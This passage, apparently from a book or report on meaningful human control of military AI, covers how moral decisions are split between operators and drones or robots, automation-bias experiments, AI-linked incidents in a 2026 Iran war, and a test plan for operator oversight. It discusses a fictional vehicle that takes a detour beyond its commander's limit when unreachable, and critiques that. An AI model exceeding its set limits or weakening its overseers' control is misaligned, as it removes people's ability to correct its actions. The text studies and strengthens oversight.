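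Even a complete table can contain a requirement that translates a value badly. One way to find such a requirement is to ask someone outside the team to design a robot that meets every requirement but fails to meet the soldiers' needs. For K1.1, that person might put the display in a vehicle 200 metres away. The display would meet the requirement that its data be no more than five seconds old, but a soldier on foot couldn't see it. The team would then have to add a requirement that a soldier can read the display while walking, in sunlight and with gloves on.

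## Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

The requirements now list moral decisions that the robot may not make. For each one, the team still has to settle who decides, when, what that person needs to know, and what the robot does if nobody answers.

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) splits moral decision-making into smaller tasks that different team members can do. Someone has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, someone has to choose, and someone may have to explain the situation to the person choosing. The paper also counts supervising, standing by and handing over as work. People who plan for an operator to "only" oversee a machine tend to overlook this work, and an operator who oversees five robots may have little attention left for anything else.

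Van Diggelen and colleagues compare ways of dividing moral decisions between people and machines, using the example of a surveillance drone. Following its mission plan, the drone flies low over an area and comes across civilians. If it stays low, it inspects the area thoroughly but invades their privacy. If it climbs, it protects their privacy but may miss something on the ground, such as a hidden weapon.

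### Deciding before the mission or during it

People can settle a moral question before it arises (prior control) or as it arises (real-time control). As with the guns at the gate, deciding earlier gives people more time but less information. A commander who plans the flight a day ahead can consult a lawyer or someone who knows the village, but doesn't know who will be outdoors. An operator watching live video can see that the people below are children walking home from school, but may have only seconds to respond.

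Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. How much can be decided in advance depends mainly on how quickly the relevant facts change. A mosque will be in the same place tomorrow, so a commander can decide today how close the drone may fly to it. A crowd can form in ten minutes, so a decision that depends on one may need real-time control. The commander can also exercise prior control quite late, for example by revising the limits an hour into the flight.

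Deciding early may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences of their decisions emerged much later.

### Five ways to divide the drone's work

A team design pattern is a reusable scheme of who does which task, and when tasks pass between person and machine. Designers draw the patterns as simple diagrams so that soldiers and engineers can discuss them together. Applied to the drone, the main ones differ in who notices the civilians and when a person decides what to do about them:

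| Pattern | Who notices the civilians | When people decide |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes over | The operator | On the spot |
| A person sets limits beforehand | The drone | Before the flight |
| Several people set limits at different levels | The drone | Before the flight, at different times |
| Prior limits with a last check | The drone, the operator or both | Before the flight and again on the spot |
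| The machine hands the decision back | The drone | On the spot |

**A person takes over.** The drone flies itself until the operator sees civilians and takes control. Suppose the operator was looking at another screen and needs 20 seconds to work out what is happening. At 15 metres per second, the drone covers 300 metres in that time and may already have filmed everyone. The record will still show that a person was in charge, which puts the operator in the moral crumple zone. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, it would be wrong to blame this operator.

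Van der Waa and colleagues point out that operators can fail to act in time because they have too much to do, or so little that they become distracted or drowsy. In both cases the drone stays low, so the machine has in effect made the decision.

The drone could climb as soon as it detects people and wait at the higher altitude for the operator's answer. This gives the operator time, but it means someone has decided beforehand to put privacy first. That default would be a bad one if the drone were protecting a patrol that needed the low-altitude picture. Every handover needs such a default, and a named person should choose it.

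**A person sets limits beforehand.** A commander forbids a drone from flying low over civilians, and the drone obeys throughout the mission. The rule fails in situations it wasn't written for. The drone will climb away even from a civilian who is waving for help beside a wrecked car.

The rule also relies on the drone to recognise civilians. If the drone mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, it stays low, even though the commander decided correctly. A cruder rule, such as staying above 120 metres within 200 metres of any house, would protect most residents without requiring the drone to classify anyone. The search would be less thorough, but the commander could predict the rule's effects much better.

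**Several people set limits at different levels.** The ministry might forbid the storage of faces, the commander might set a minimum altitude over villages, and a briefing officer might draw the route. Each of them knows something the others don't. But all three may assume someone else has checked whether it is market day, and afterwards it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The limits can also conflict, for instance if low cloud blocks the view from the minimum altitude. One person should therefore read all the limits together before the flight and have the authority to change or cancel it.

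**Prior limits with a last check.** The drone follows the commander's limits, and an operator confirms the decision just before the drone acts. This is the best of the five when there is a reliable radio link and enough time. But an operator who knows a senior officer has already approved the plan may approve it again without much thought. The check adds control only if the operator looks for things the planners couldn't have known, so the screen should highlight what has changed since the briefing.

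Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that, for armed drones, a last check may also protect pilots from the emotional suffering that can follow killing at long range. They don't test this, and the check could instead add to that suffering, because the person who makes it may also have to watch the strike.

**The machine returns the decision to a person.** When the drone detects a morally sensitive situation, it prompts a person to decide. The operator no longer has to watch constantly, but the drone can't flag an issue that its designers left out. If they designed it to detect only people, it will fly low over an empty cemetery without prompting anyone.

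*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested this arrangement with 72 participants, who worked with a robot to rescue victims from a simulated fire in a building with 14 offices. The robot used ratings that 54 other people had given to similar situations to predict how morally sensitive each decision was. For example, it rated the decision whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim. It then either decided itself or left the decision to the participant, who could also take decisions back from the robot.

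Each participant worked with one robot that kept many decisions and another that kept few. Moral trust, agreement with the robot and meaningful human control were all higher with the one that kept few. Participants also took back more decisions when the robot explained the possible consequences, especially in more sensitive situations. This suggests that a machine should err toward handing back too many decisions rather than too few, and should mention who might get hurt. But the participants came from a university and the researchers' personal contacts. Each also supervised only one robot at a time, and an operator with five might not welcome the extra decisions.

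A machine could also make the moral decision itself, using a model of human values. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that people might control such a machine indirectly if all its values came from humans. They acknowledge that the technology is at an early stage, and counting this as control would stretch their own definition of the term.

None of these patterns guarantees control. They are most useful for finding questions that a plan leaves unanswered, such as who is watching when the drone reaches the village.

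### What each kind of control demands of people

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five broader patterns of control. They number them in order of complexity and specify what people have to know for each one to work.

| Pattern | How people control the machine | What they need | Example |
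|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | One operator directs or supervises it | Situation awareness | A small reconnaissance drone |
| 2. Distributed real-time | Several people share the control | A complete picture between them, though each may hold only part of it | The Reaper, with a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst |
| 3. Prior | Someone gives it precise instructions beforehand | The ability to anticipate the moral problems it will meet | The radar-seeking loitering munition |
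| 4. Goal-based | Someone gives it a goal, and it chooses the actions | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how it turns goals into actions | The face-seeking drone |
| 5. Teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to | Justified trust in the machine, and readiness to step in | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

The munition's flying time is limited to two hours, partly so that its user doesn't have to predict further ahead. In the researchers' view, the face-seeking drone fails the fourth pattern because its operator is unlikely to know how it would respond to a lookalike, a half-hidden face or a target surrounded by bystanders. They considered the fifth pattern not yet feasible when they wrote, because even the most advanced AI showed only elementary teamwork.

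They illustrate the third pattern with a drone that photographs a village from low altitude. The planner routes it around the sacred buildings, but it meets a funeral procession. The researchers write that such an oversight could mean a loss of control. Taken literally, this means that whether the plan was under control would depend on whether there happened to be a funeral that day, and nobody would know until the drone came back. It would be more practical to judge the planner's foresight by what the planner could reasonably have found out, perhaps by phoning someone in the village.

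The researchers advise using the simplest pattern unless there is a compelling reason for a more complex one, such as a need for speed or radio silence, a poor link, or too many machines for their operators. More complex patterns make it harder to hold people responsible, because more people are involved and their control is less direct. Danger and unpredictability also favour simpler patterns. These conditions can conflict, as in a town where the enemy jams the radio. The operator can't supervise the drone, which favours a more complex pattern, but nobody can predict what it will meet, which favours a simpler one. In that case, there may be no acceptable way to divide the work, and the commander shouldn't send the drone.

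### Where the machine may operate at all

Engineers who build automated cars define an operational design domain, the conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which a car can drive itself. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea to a moral operational design domain, which also accounts for what a system ought to do. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but that is not normally an acceptable use.

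Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales, can fire by itself at missiles approaching a ship. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews use this autonomous mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Crews don't have time to approve each shot, so the important moral decision is when to switch the mode on.

The domain sets limits on the ship's location and surroundings, and both can change. The ship may approach a harbour, or a ferry may come within range of the debris. Someone therefore has to monitor these limits and have the authority to switch the mode off. For the surveillance drone, the domain might cover open country in daylight for up to two hours after the commander last checked the plan. The time limit matters because the commander's information becomes outdated even if the drone stays within the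 permitted area.

Van Diggelen and colleagues say the domain is empty for machines that can do great harm and are too unpredictable to control, meaning that nobody should use them anywhere. They oppose banning a technology everywhere just because it fails in some settings, since soldiers may then have to face gunfire in a robot's place. For example, they would allow armed ground robots on an open battlefield but not in a town. This is sensible as long as the army keeps the robots out of towns, which may be difficult once a battle moves into one.

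### What prior decisions save and what they cost

Prior control can also reduce the workload that worried the Dutch soldiers. For example, if five robots each requested approval from one operator 12 times an hour, and each answer took 20 seconds, the operator would spend 20 minutes of every hour answering 60 requests. If the commander decided three quarters of these cases before the mission, the remaining 15 requests would take 5 minutes.

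The robots also wait less. If requests arrive at random, about one in three arrives while the operator is handling another. At 15 requests an hour, this falls to about one in twelve.

The saving would probably be smaller, because the quickest requests are the easiest to settle in advance. Suppose 45 of the 60 take 10 seconds each and the other 15 take 50 seconds each. The total is still 20 minutes, but settling the 45 quick ones in advance leaves 12.5 minutes of work instead of 5. A team that plans for 5 minutes might give the operator too many robots to handle.

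The drawback is that 45 decisions an hour are made without review by anyone who can see the current situation. Suppose the operator would have agreed with the commander's rule in 43 of those cases. The team has then given up control over the other two. This hardly matters if a robot enters an empty kitchen, but it matters a great deal if the robot leaves a casualty to search another room. An operator answering a request every minute would also have made mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the rule and a hurried person, and the prior decisions could easily be better.

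The team should therefore choose which requests to settle based on what they concern, rather than aim for a percentage. A request is a good candidate if its answer depends on facts known before the mission and someone can undo a mistake. A request to use the stairs qualifies, but a request to move on from a casualty doesn't, even if the robot makes it often.

### How far prior control can go

Hepworth and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control is the wrong aim for advanced military robots. Constant supervision depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it sacrifices the speed that makes the robots useful. Armies already have an alternative called mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Robots would receive orders the same way, and people would remain accountable through the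 chain of command.

This dispute is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which leaves out most prior control. A commander who sets a robot's limits and lets it work alone is already doing something close to what they call command.

The disagreement is about what happens when the limits no longer fit the situation. In the paper's fictional example, an unmanned vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital for surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander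 finds out partway through the journey and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative one would expect from a human subordinate. The detour may well have been the right choice, and on a one-hour journey it exceeded the limit by only 72 seconds. But the commander approved it too late to decide whether the vehicle should take it. The order also included no instructions for what the vehicle should do if it couldn't reach anyone. By the same reasoning, the vehicle might have taken a route with a 20% delay, and the soldier might have died on the way.

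Human subordinates also exceed their orders, but commanders can check their understanding beforehand. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe a confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and a back briefing, in which they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission. The vehicle in the example gives a back briefing too, but a machine can repeat an order correctly and still weigh its parts differently from the commander. After years of shared training, a commander can often guess what a sergeant will do in an unexpected situation. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines and regard shared understanding between people and machines as an open research problem.

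In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) makes a more careful case for weapons that nobody supervises after launch, arguing that they can extend a person's will if that person sets the rules they follow. People then control the "policy loop", where they set the rules, even though they are absent from the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. They can limit the weapon's range, explosives, operating time and area, choose which sensors must agree before it fires, and list what it must not strike.

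Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its user might keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night when nobody is likely to be driving a bulldozer. Wood concedes that the user must know the weapon well, that its use must be limited to a narrow time and place, and that the weapon must not learn in the field.

These conditions make the argument fairly persuasive, but Wood uses "control" in a weaker sense than the one designers need. On Wood's account, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still controls the rifle, though in a criminally negligent way. Similarly, a commander who launches the anti-tank weapon knowing that it might hit a bulldozer remains in control. Under the definition of meaningful human control used here, people also need the information to decide well, so the commander would need good grounds for believing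 there are no bulldozers in the area.

Wood's most convincing warning is against relying on a person's presence to ensure human control. Software that recommends targets leaves the final choice to a person, but an operator who simply accepts its recommendations has handed over the judgement, even though they still press the button. That operator may have less control over a strike than a commander who set tight limits the day before.

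The main reply to both arguments is that broad instructions leave the moral choice to the machine. In their paper on control patterns, van Diggelen and colleagues give the examples of telling a machine to target all hostiles or to win the battle. The commander would set the goal, but the machine would have to work out who is hostile and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable for the sake of victory. They conclude that goal-based control is not enough for such orders.

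This reply is right, but it doesn't count against every machine that acts alone. Commanders can control a machine in advance to the extent that they can predict what it will do when two goals conflict. That could be possible for Wood's weapon in a desert at night. It wasn't for Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle, which was ordered to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay, because nobody had said which goal to give up if the track was blocked and the radio was dead. The commander could have added one more order, telling the vehicle to accept a delay of up to 10% if it couldn't reach anyone, and beyond that to leave cover and take the fastest route. The vehicle would still have acted alone at the fallen tree, but the commander would already have decided how long the wounded soldier could wait so that the vehicle could stay hidden.

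## Testing whether operators have control

An order like that gives the commander control only if the vehicle obeys it and the commander has foreseen where obeying it could lead. A diagram of who decides what can't show whether either condition is met. To find out, a team has to put people and machines into situations where control might fail and record what happens.

### Three measures

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend testing designs repeatedly in the laboratory, because a failure there doesn't harm civilians. They propose measuring whether people feel in control, whether they can make the moral decisions, and whether the team's behaviour matches their values.

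Researchers measure experienced control with questionnaires and interviews. The Dutch soldiers' virtual mission was partly a test of this kind. This is the easiest way to measure control, and a low score is a useful warning because soldiers who feel powerless may leave the robot in the vehicle. But people can feel more or less control than they have. A soldier who approves every request may feel in charge despite never refusing the robot anything. A commander may feel helpless watching the robot even though it is following sensible limits he or she set the day before.

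Moral ability means that whoever made the decision, during the mission or beforehand, had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and understand the moral consequences.

Van Diggelen and colleagues don't prescribe an instrument for testing control, but a team can test both operators and planners. It can pause an exercise to question operators, as with the robot's display, and log how many seconds each one had before an answer would have come too late. Planners can list the difficult situations they expect, and the team can compare the list with the situations that arise when the machine is used. If a planner foresees nine of twelve, the other three show where the plan needs a real-time decision. A good score doesn't prove that people use their ability. A soldier may know that smoke makes the robot unreliable, have a minute to spare, and accept its report anyway.

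The remaining measure is values evaluation. No document lists a particular soldier's moral values, so van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. Their answers may depend on luck. If the robot skips a room that turns out to be empty, a soldier may approve of a decision that would have seemed terrible if a child had been inside. Asking once before revealing what was in the room and once after can reduce this problem.

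A match with the soldier's values also doesn't show that the soldier controlled the robot. A robot that ignored every command but happened to do what the soldier wanted would get a perfect score. Asking only the soldier leaves out the residents, so the team should show recordings to civilians and ask them as well.

None of these measures directly counts how often a person stops the machine from doing something wrong. A test needs that count too.

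### Counting the errors that people stop

Suppose the house-search robot reports 100 rooms as clear and has missed a casualty in 10 of them. The operator makes the final decision on all 100 rooms and may sincerely report being in control, but stops only 2 of the 10 errors and accepts the other 8.

The usual accuracy figure hides the problem. The table compares this operator with two others who receive the same reports.

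| Operator | Errors stopped, out of 10 | Correct reports refused, out of 90 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 2 | 0 | 92 |
| Refuses every fifth report without looking | 2 on average | 18 | 74 |
| Checks carefully | 8 | 9 | 89 |

The careful operator makes fewer correct decisions than the one who accepts nearly everything, and fewer than the robot would have made alone. But the careful operator leaves two casualties behind instead of eight, though nine rooms are searched again for nothing. Most people would consider that worthwhile. The operator who refuses reports without looking stops as many errors as the careful one, so a test also has to count mistaken refusals.

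Operators can also kill people by wrongly rejecting a system's output. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### What experiments have found

Two older studies show why it matters to watch what people do as well as ask them. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), by van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, used a simulated medical triage task with too few resources for all the patients. Health-care professionals worked with a software agent that explained its reasoning, under three team designs that gave it different amounts of autonomy. They made little use of the explanations during the task but said afterwards that they were useful, so interviews alone would have suggested that the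 explanations were working. The researchers suspected that the professionals made little use of them because of time pressure or too much trust in the agent.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, said to come from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answers. The researchers looked for automation bias (relying on a machine too much) and algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice too readily). Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those with the most background in it.

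In the most relevant recent experiment, Kahn and colleagues repeated this task in May 2025 with 236 officer cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were about the same age and had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft by the shape of their wings and tail, and had seven or ten seconds for each. A random draw determined whether the advice was right.

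The analysis used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a visual guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusted for this, but it couldn't adjust for every other difference between the volunteer cadets and an online panel from three years earlier.

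The result on algorithm aversion is much harder to interpret. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. Its cadet figures cover 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

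If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, cadets "rejected" 229 of roughly 258 correct recommendations, or 89%. That rate is too high to plausibly reflect distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own first answers. A team that runs its own test should count rejections only when the person's first answer differed from the machine's.

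The researchers' description of the adviser also affected the cadets' answers. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were relying on a claim about testing, as soldiers have to rely on a manufacturer's claims.

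Other features of the experiment probably made over-reliance look rarer than it would be in service. The advice didn't come from an AI model and was wrong about half the time. Machines in service should be right far more often, and a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

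Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how armed forces interact with AI. A team therefore can't look up its operators' error rate and has to measure it while they use its own machine.

### How little eight people can prove

Trials with military participants are often small. For example, if eight soldiers try a robot and all eight report being in control, that is too small a sample to conclude that nearly every soldier would.

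If 31% of all operators lack control, the chance that eight randomly chosen operators all have it is 0.69^8, or about 5%. A trial in which all eight participants report control therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that up to 31% of operators lack it. When all n participants report control, the general formula for this one-sided bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Participants, all reporting control | Share of operators who could still lack it |
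|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The largest of the six US Army events described earlier had 26 participants. Even if all 26 had passed a test of control, one in nine operators overall could still lack it.

The real uncertainty is larger, because soldiers from a few squads aren't a random sample. The formula also assumes that people who report control have it. The operator who accepted eight of ten errors shows that this assumption is unsafe. The team can also apply the formula to what operators do. If 59 operators each face one serious error and all of them stop it, the team can be 95% confident that at most 5% of operators would miss that error under the same conditions.

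### Two incidents from the war with Iran

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. The report, which circulated across the military in the spring, during the war with Iran, stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Officials called off the operation after determining that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*). Two of CNN's sources described plans for armed personnel to board the ship, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air (The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*).

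The whole account depends on four anonymous sources. US Central Command had not responded to a request for comment when AFP published its story, and CNN couldn't learn what the ship was really carrying. The summaries also differ on who caught the error. AFP credits officials, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at a special operations command.

If the account is right, an analyst wrote the report, officers read it, and commanders planned the boarding, so people made every decision. A laboratory test of the analyst and the chatbot could have measured how often the analyst checks the chatbot's answers, but it would have left out the officers, who apparently received a finished report without knowing how it had been produced. A test should therefore plant an error at the start of the chain, then record how far it travels and who first asks for the evidence.

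The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is better documented, though AI's part in it is not. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had found that the US military fired on the school because of a "targeting error". It put the death toll at 175 or more, while a United Nations mission later reported 157. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July. The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October.

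Accounts of AI's role come from press reports and personal opinions:

- Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled targeting software, had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that didn't share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note identified the site as a school.
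- David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. That is an opinion, and EconoTimes describes AI's role as unresolved.

The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the reporting behind it. The article, from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased review. It lists over-reliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts.

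Even if Petraeus is right, it remains unclear whether anyone had meaningful control. A person who approved the strike without seeing the analyst's note would have lacked the most important fact. Investigators would need to find out what was on that person's screen and how long they had to look at it.

The pace of the campaign makes the second question pressing. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets long before, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

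Maven also lets far fewer people do the work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 20-person exercise unit that matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If both handle the same number of targets, each person in the smaller unit is responsible for about a hundred times as many. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army can instruct people, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault lies with senior officers, and a test that measures only the operators would not detect it.

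The two incidents show which situations a test should include, but not how often AI-assisted decisions go wrong, because nobody has published how many went right.

### A test plan

The plan below is for the house-search robot, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. **Set the pass marks first.** A named official outside the project signs them before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the team will be tempted to decide that whatever the robot achieved was good enough.
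2. **Recruit ordinary soldiers.** The team needs about 60, from several units, who have completed the standard training. Soldiers who helped develop the robot know its faults too well.
3. **Run the search without the robot.** Soldiers on their own also miss casualties, and the team needs to know how many.
4. **Test normal conditions for long enough to be boring.** The robot should be right as often as it would be in service. One serious error should come late in a two-hour session, after a long series of correct reports.
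5. **Degrade the conditions.** Fill rooms with smoke, cut the radio link and freeze the camera picture without warning.
6. **Add time pressure.** Shorten the time for each answer, or add robots, until performance drops. The team then knows how many robots one soldier can supervise.
7. **Plant different kinds of error.** In one room the robot confidently reports that nobody is there. In another it finds a casualty and sends no alert. A third error goes into the briefing, so that soldiers start with a false belief.
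8. **Test refusals.** Include correct proposals that look odd, to see whether soldiers refuse them needlessly. When someone refuses a proposal, check that the robot actually changes what it does and that no sergeant punishes the refusal.
9. **Apply the three measures afterwards.** Ask about experienced control before revealing the planted errors. Then compare the answers with the logs and ask whether the decisions were right.

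Steps 4 and 7 conflict. Planting many errors makes the results more precise, but soldiers then learn to distrust the robot and check it more than they would on a real mission. The team should plant only one serious error in each soldier's normal session and save the rest for later sessions. Sixty soldiers would then provide at most 60 independent answers.

A stricter pass mark gives more assurance but fails more good robots. If all 60 soldiers must stop the serious error, a pass lets the team be 95% confident that at most 5% of operators would miss it. But a good robot whose operators miss the error only 2% of the time would fail this test about 70% of the time. Allowing one miss cuts that risk to about a third, but raises the upper limit on the share of operators who might miss the error to about 8%. The official should choose the pass mark before the trial, based on how much harm a miss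 would do, with a stricter mark for missing a casualty than for making an unnecessary second search.

Some results should stop the robot from entering service, and others call for a narrower remedy:

| Result | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The robot takes a listed moral decision because nobody answered, even once | Do not field it |
| The stop command fails while the radio link works | Do not field it |
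| More soldiers miss the serious error in normal conditions than the pass mark allows | Do not field it |
| Soldiers refuse wrong reports no more often than correct ones | Do not field it, because their approval adds nothing |
| Soldiers usually have less time than they need to decide | Do not field it at that pace or with that many robots |
| Soldiers pass in clear air but fail in smoke | Field it only if commanders can keep it out of smoke |
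| Soldiers pass every test but feel little control | Delay it and find out why |

High scores for experienced control should never offset a failure to catch planted errors. Soldiers who wrongly believe they are in control have no reason to ask for help or check more carefully, so this is more dangerous than a failure they notice.

The strongest objection to these rules is that they could keep a useful machine out of service. Suppose soldiers working alone miss 12 casualties in 100, and soldiers with the robot miss 6 but can't tell its good reports from its bad ones. Refusing to field the robot would then lead to more deaths. But the baseline run also suggests a way to keep most of the benefit. The robot could search ahead and call soldiers to anyone it finds, while soldiers still walk through every room it reports as clear. This would be slower than relying on the robot, but soldiers could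 still find casualties it missed.

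## Keeping control during training, deployment and review

A pass in that trial applies only to the software, soldiers and conditions tested. All of them can change within a year, sometimes without anyone noticing that the change affects control.

An update can weaken control even when it improves the robot. Suppose soldiers have learned that the robot misses people in smoke, so they search smoky rooms themselves. A new version rarely misses people in smoke but misses people lying under tables more often than the old one did. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but the soldiers still double-check smoky rooms instead of rooms with tables.

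The unit also loses soldiers who passed the trial. If a third leave each year, only 44% remain after two years. Those who stay may lose their skill at searching without the robot. Thales, a defence manufacturer, warns in *Human-Machine Teaming* that over-reliance on automation can lead to such "skill fade", though it gives no figure for how fast this happens.

Pressure to go faster is harder to spot because going faster usually works at first. A commander who has to clear forty houses before dark might cut the robot's wait at a bedroom door from 30 seconds to 10. If nothing goes wrong, the next commander may treat 10 seconds as normal. After a symposium on human control, NATO's Science and Technology Organisation (STO) was concerned that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)".

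### One drone mission from planning to review

The comprehensive human oversight framework is a grid for checking who oversees a machine and when. Its columns are the periods before, during and after deployment. Its rows are governance (the institutions that supervise), the socio-technical layer (the people who direct and use the machine) and the technical layer (the machine itself). In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) describe two gaps when a drone flies autonomously. No institution oversees it during the flight, and its operator no longer exercises the usual ongoing control.

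They try to fill these gaps with the "glass box" method, which treats the drone as a black box and surrounds it with a process anyone can follow. Staff check only the drone's inputs and outputs, because manufacturers often keep their software secret and many of the people overseeing a flight couldn't interpret the code. In the interpretation stage, people turn values into norms and then into requirements on the observable behaviour of the drone and its operators. In the observation stage, they test whether each requirement was met. A forum then reviews what people did, and its findings shape the norms for the next flight.

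The paper's example is an unarmed surveillance drone that has no contact with its operator while flying. It must stay inside its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid a place where an enemy could interfere with its electronics. Verdiesen and colleagues took these norms from existing Dutch military practice without asking anyone about values. Verdiesen and Dignum later held their two expert panels partly to add that step.

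Before the flight, a planner checks that there is a map and that the weather is good enough for the camera. The planner then confirms the boundaries of all three areas, and the flight path is calculated from them. If nobody knows where the area of operations ends, the planner has to find out before continuing. Someone then approves the mission, or refuses it and gives a reason, which the planner has to resolve.

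After the drone lands, staff check whether it respected the three norms and, separately, whether it followed the planned path. Both results go into a debrief report. Together, the two checks can show where an investigation should begin:

| | Stayed out of the restricted zone | Entered the restricted zone |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the planned path | No fault on this norm | Examine the map, the plan and the approval |
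| Left the planned path | Examine the drone and possible jamming, even though it broke no norm | Examine the drone and possible jamming, then ask whether the plan left enough margin |

Suppose the drone followed its path exactly but entered the zone because the planner's map was a month old. Without the check on the path, it would be easy to blame the operator who launched the drone.

Verdiesen and colleagues wrote the procedure in Coloured Petri Nets, a modelling language in which tokens move from one step to the next, and ran what they call a toy example as a computer simulation. This shows that an army could specify the procedure precisely, but the researchers did not test it with a real drone and left evaluation by experts to later work.

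All three norms set boundaries on a map, so they are unusually easy to check. However, a drone could stay within all three and still film a family in their courtyard. A minimum height near houses would be just as easy to check, but a rule to film only what the mission needs would require someone to look through the footage, which invades the family's privacy again. The flight log may also be wrong if an enemy has fed the drone false position signals, so staff should compare some of the drone's pictures with the map.

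Thorough checks take time, and Verdiesen and colleagues suggest making some of them at random intervals. Faults then take longer to find. If a fault sends the drone into the zone on one flight in ten, staff who check every flight will find it after ten flights on average, compared with fifty if they check one flight in five.

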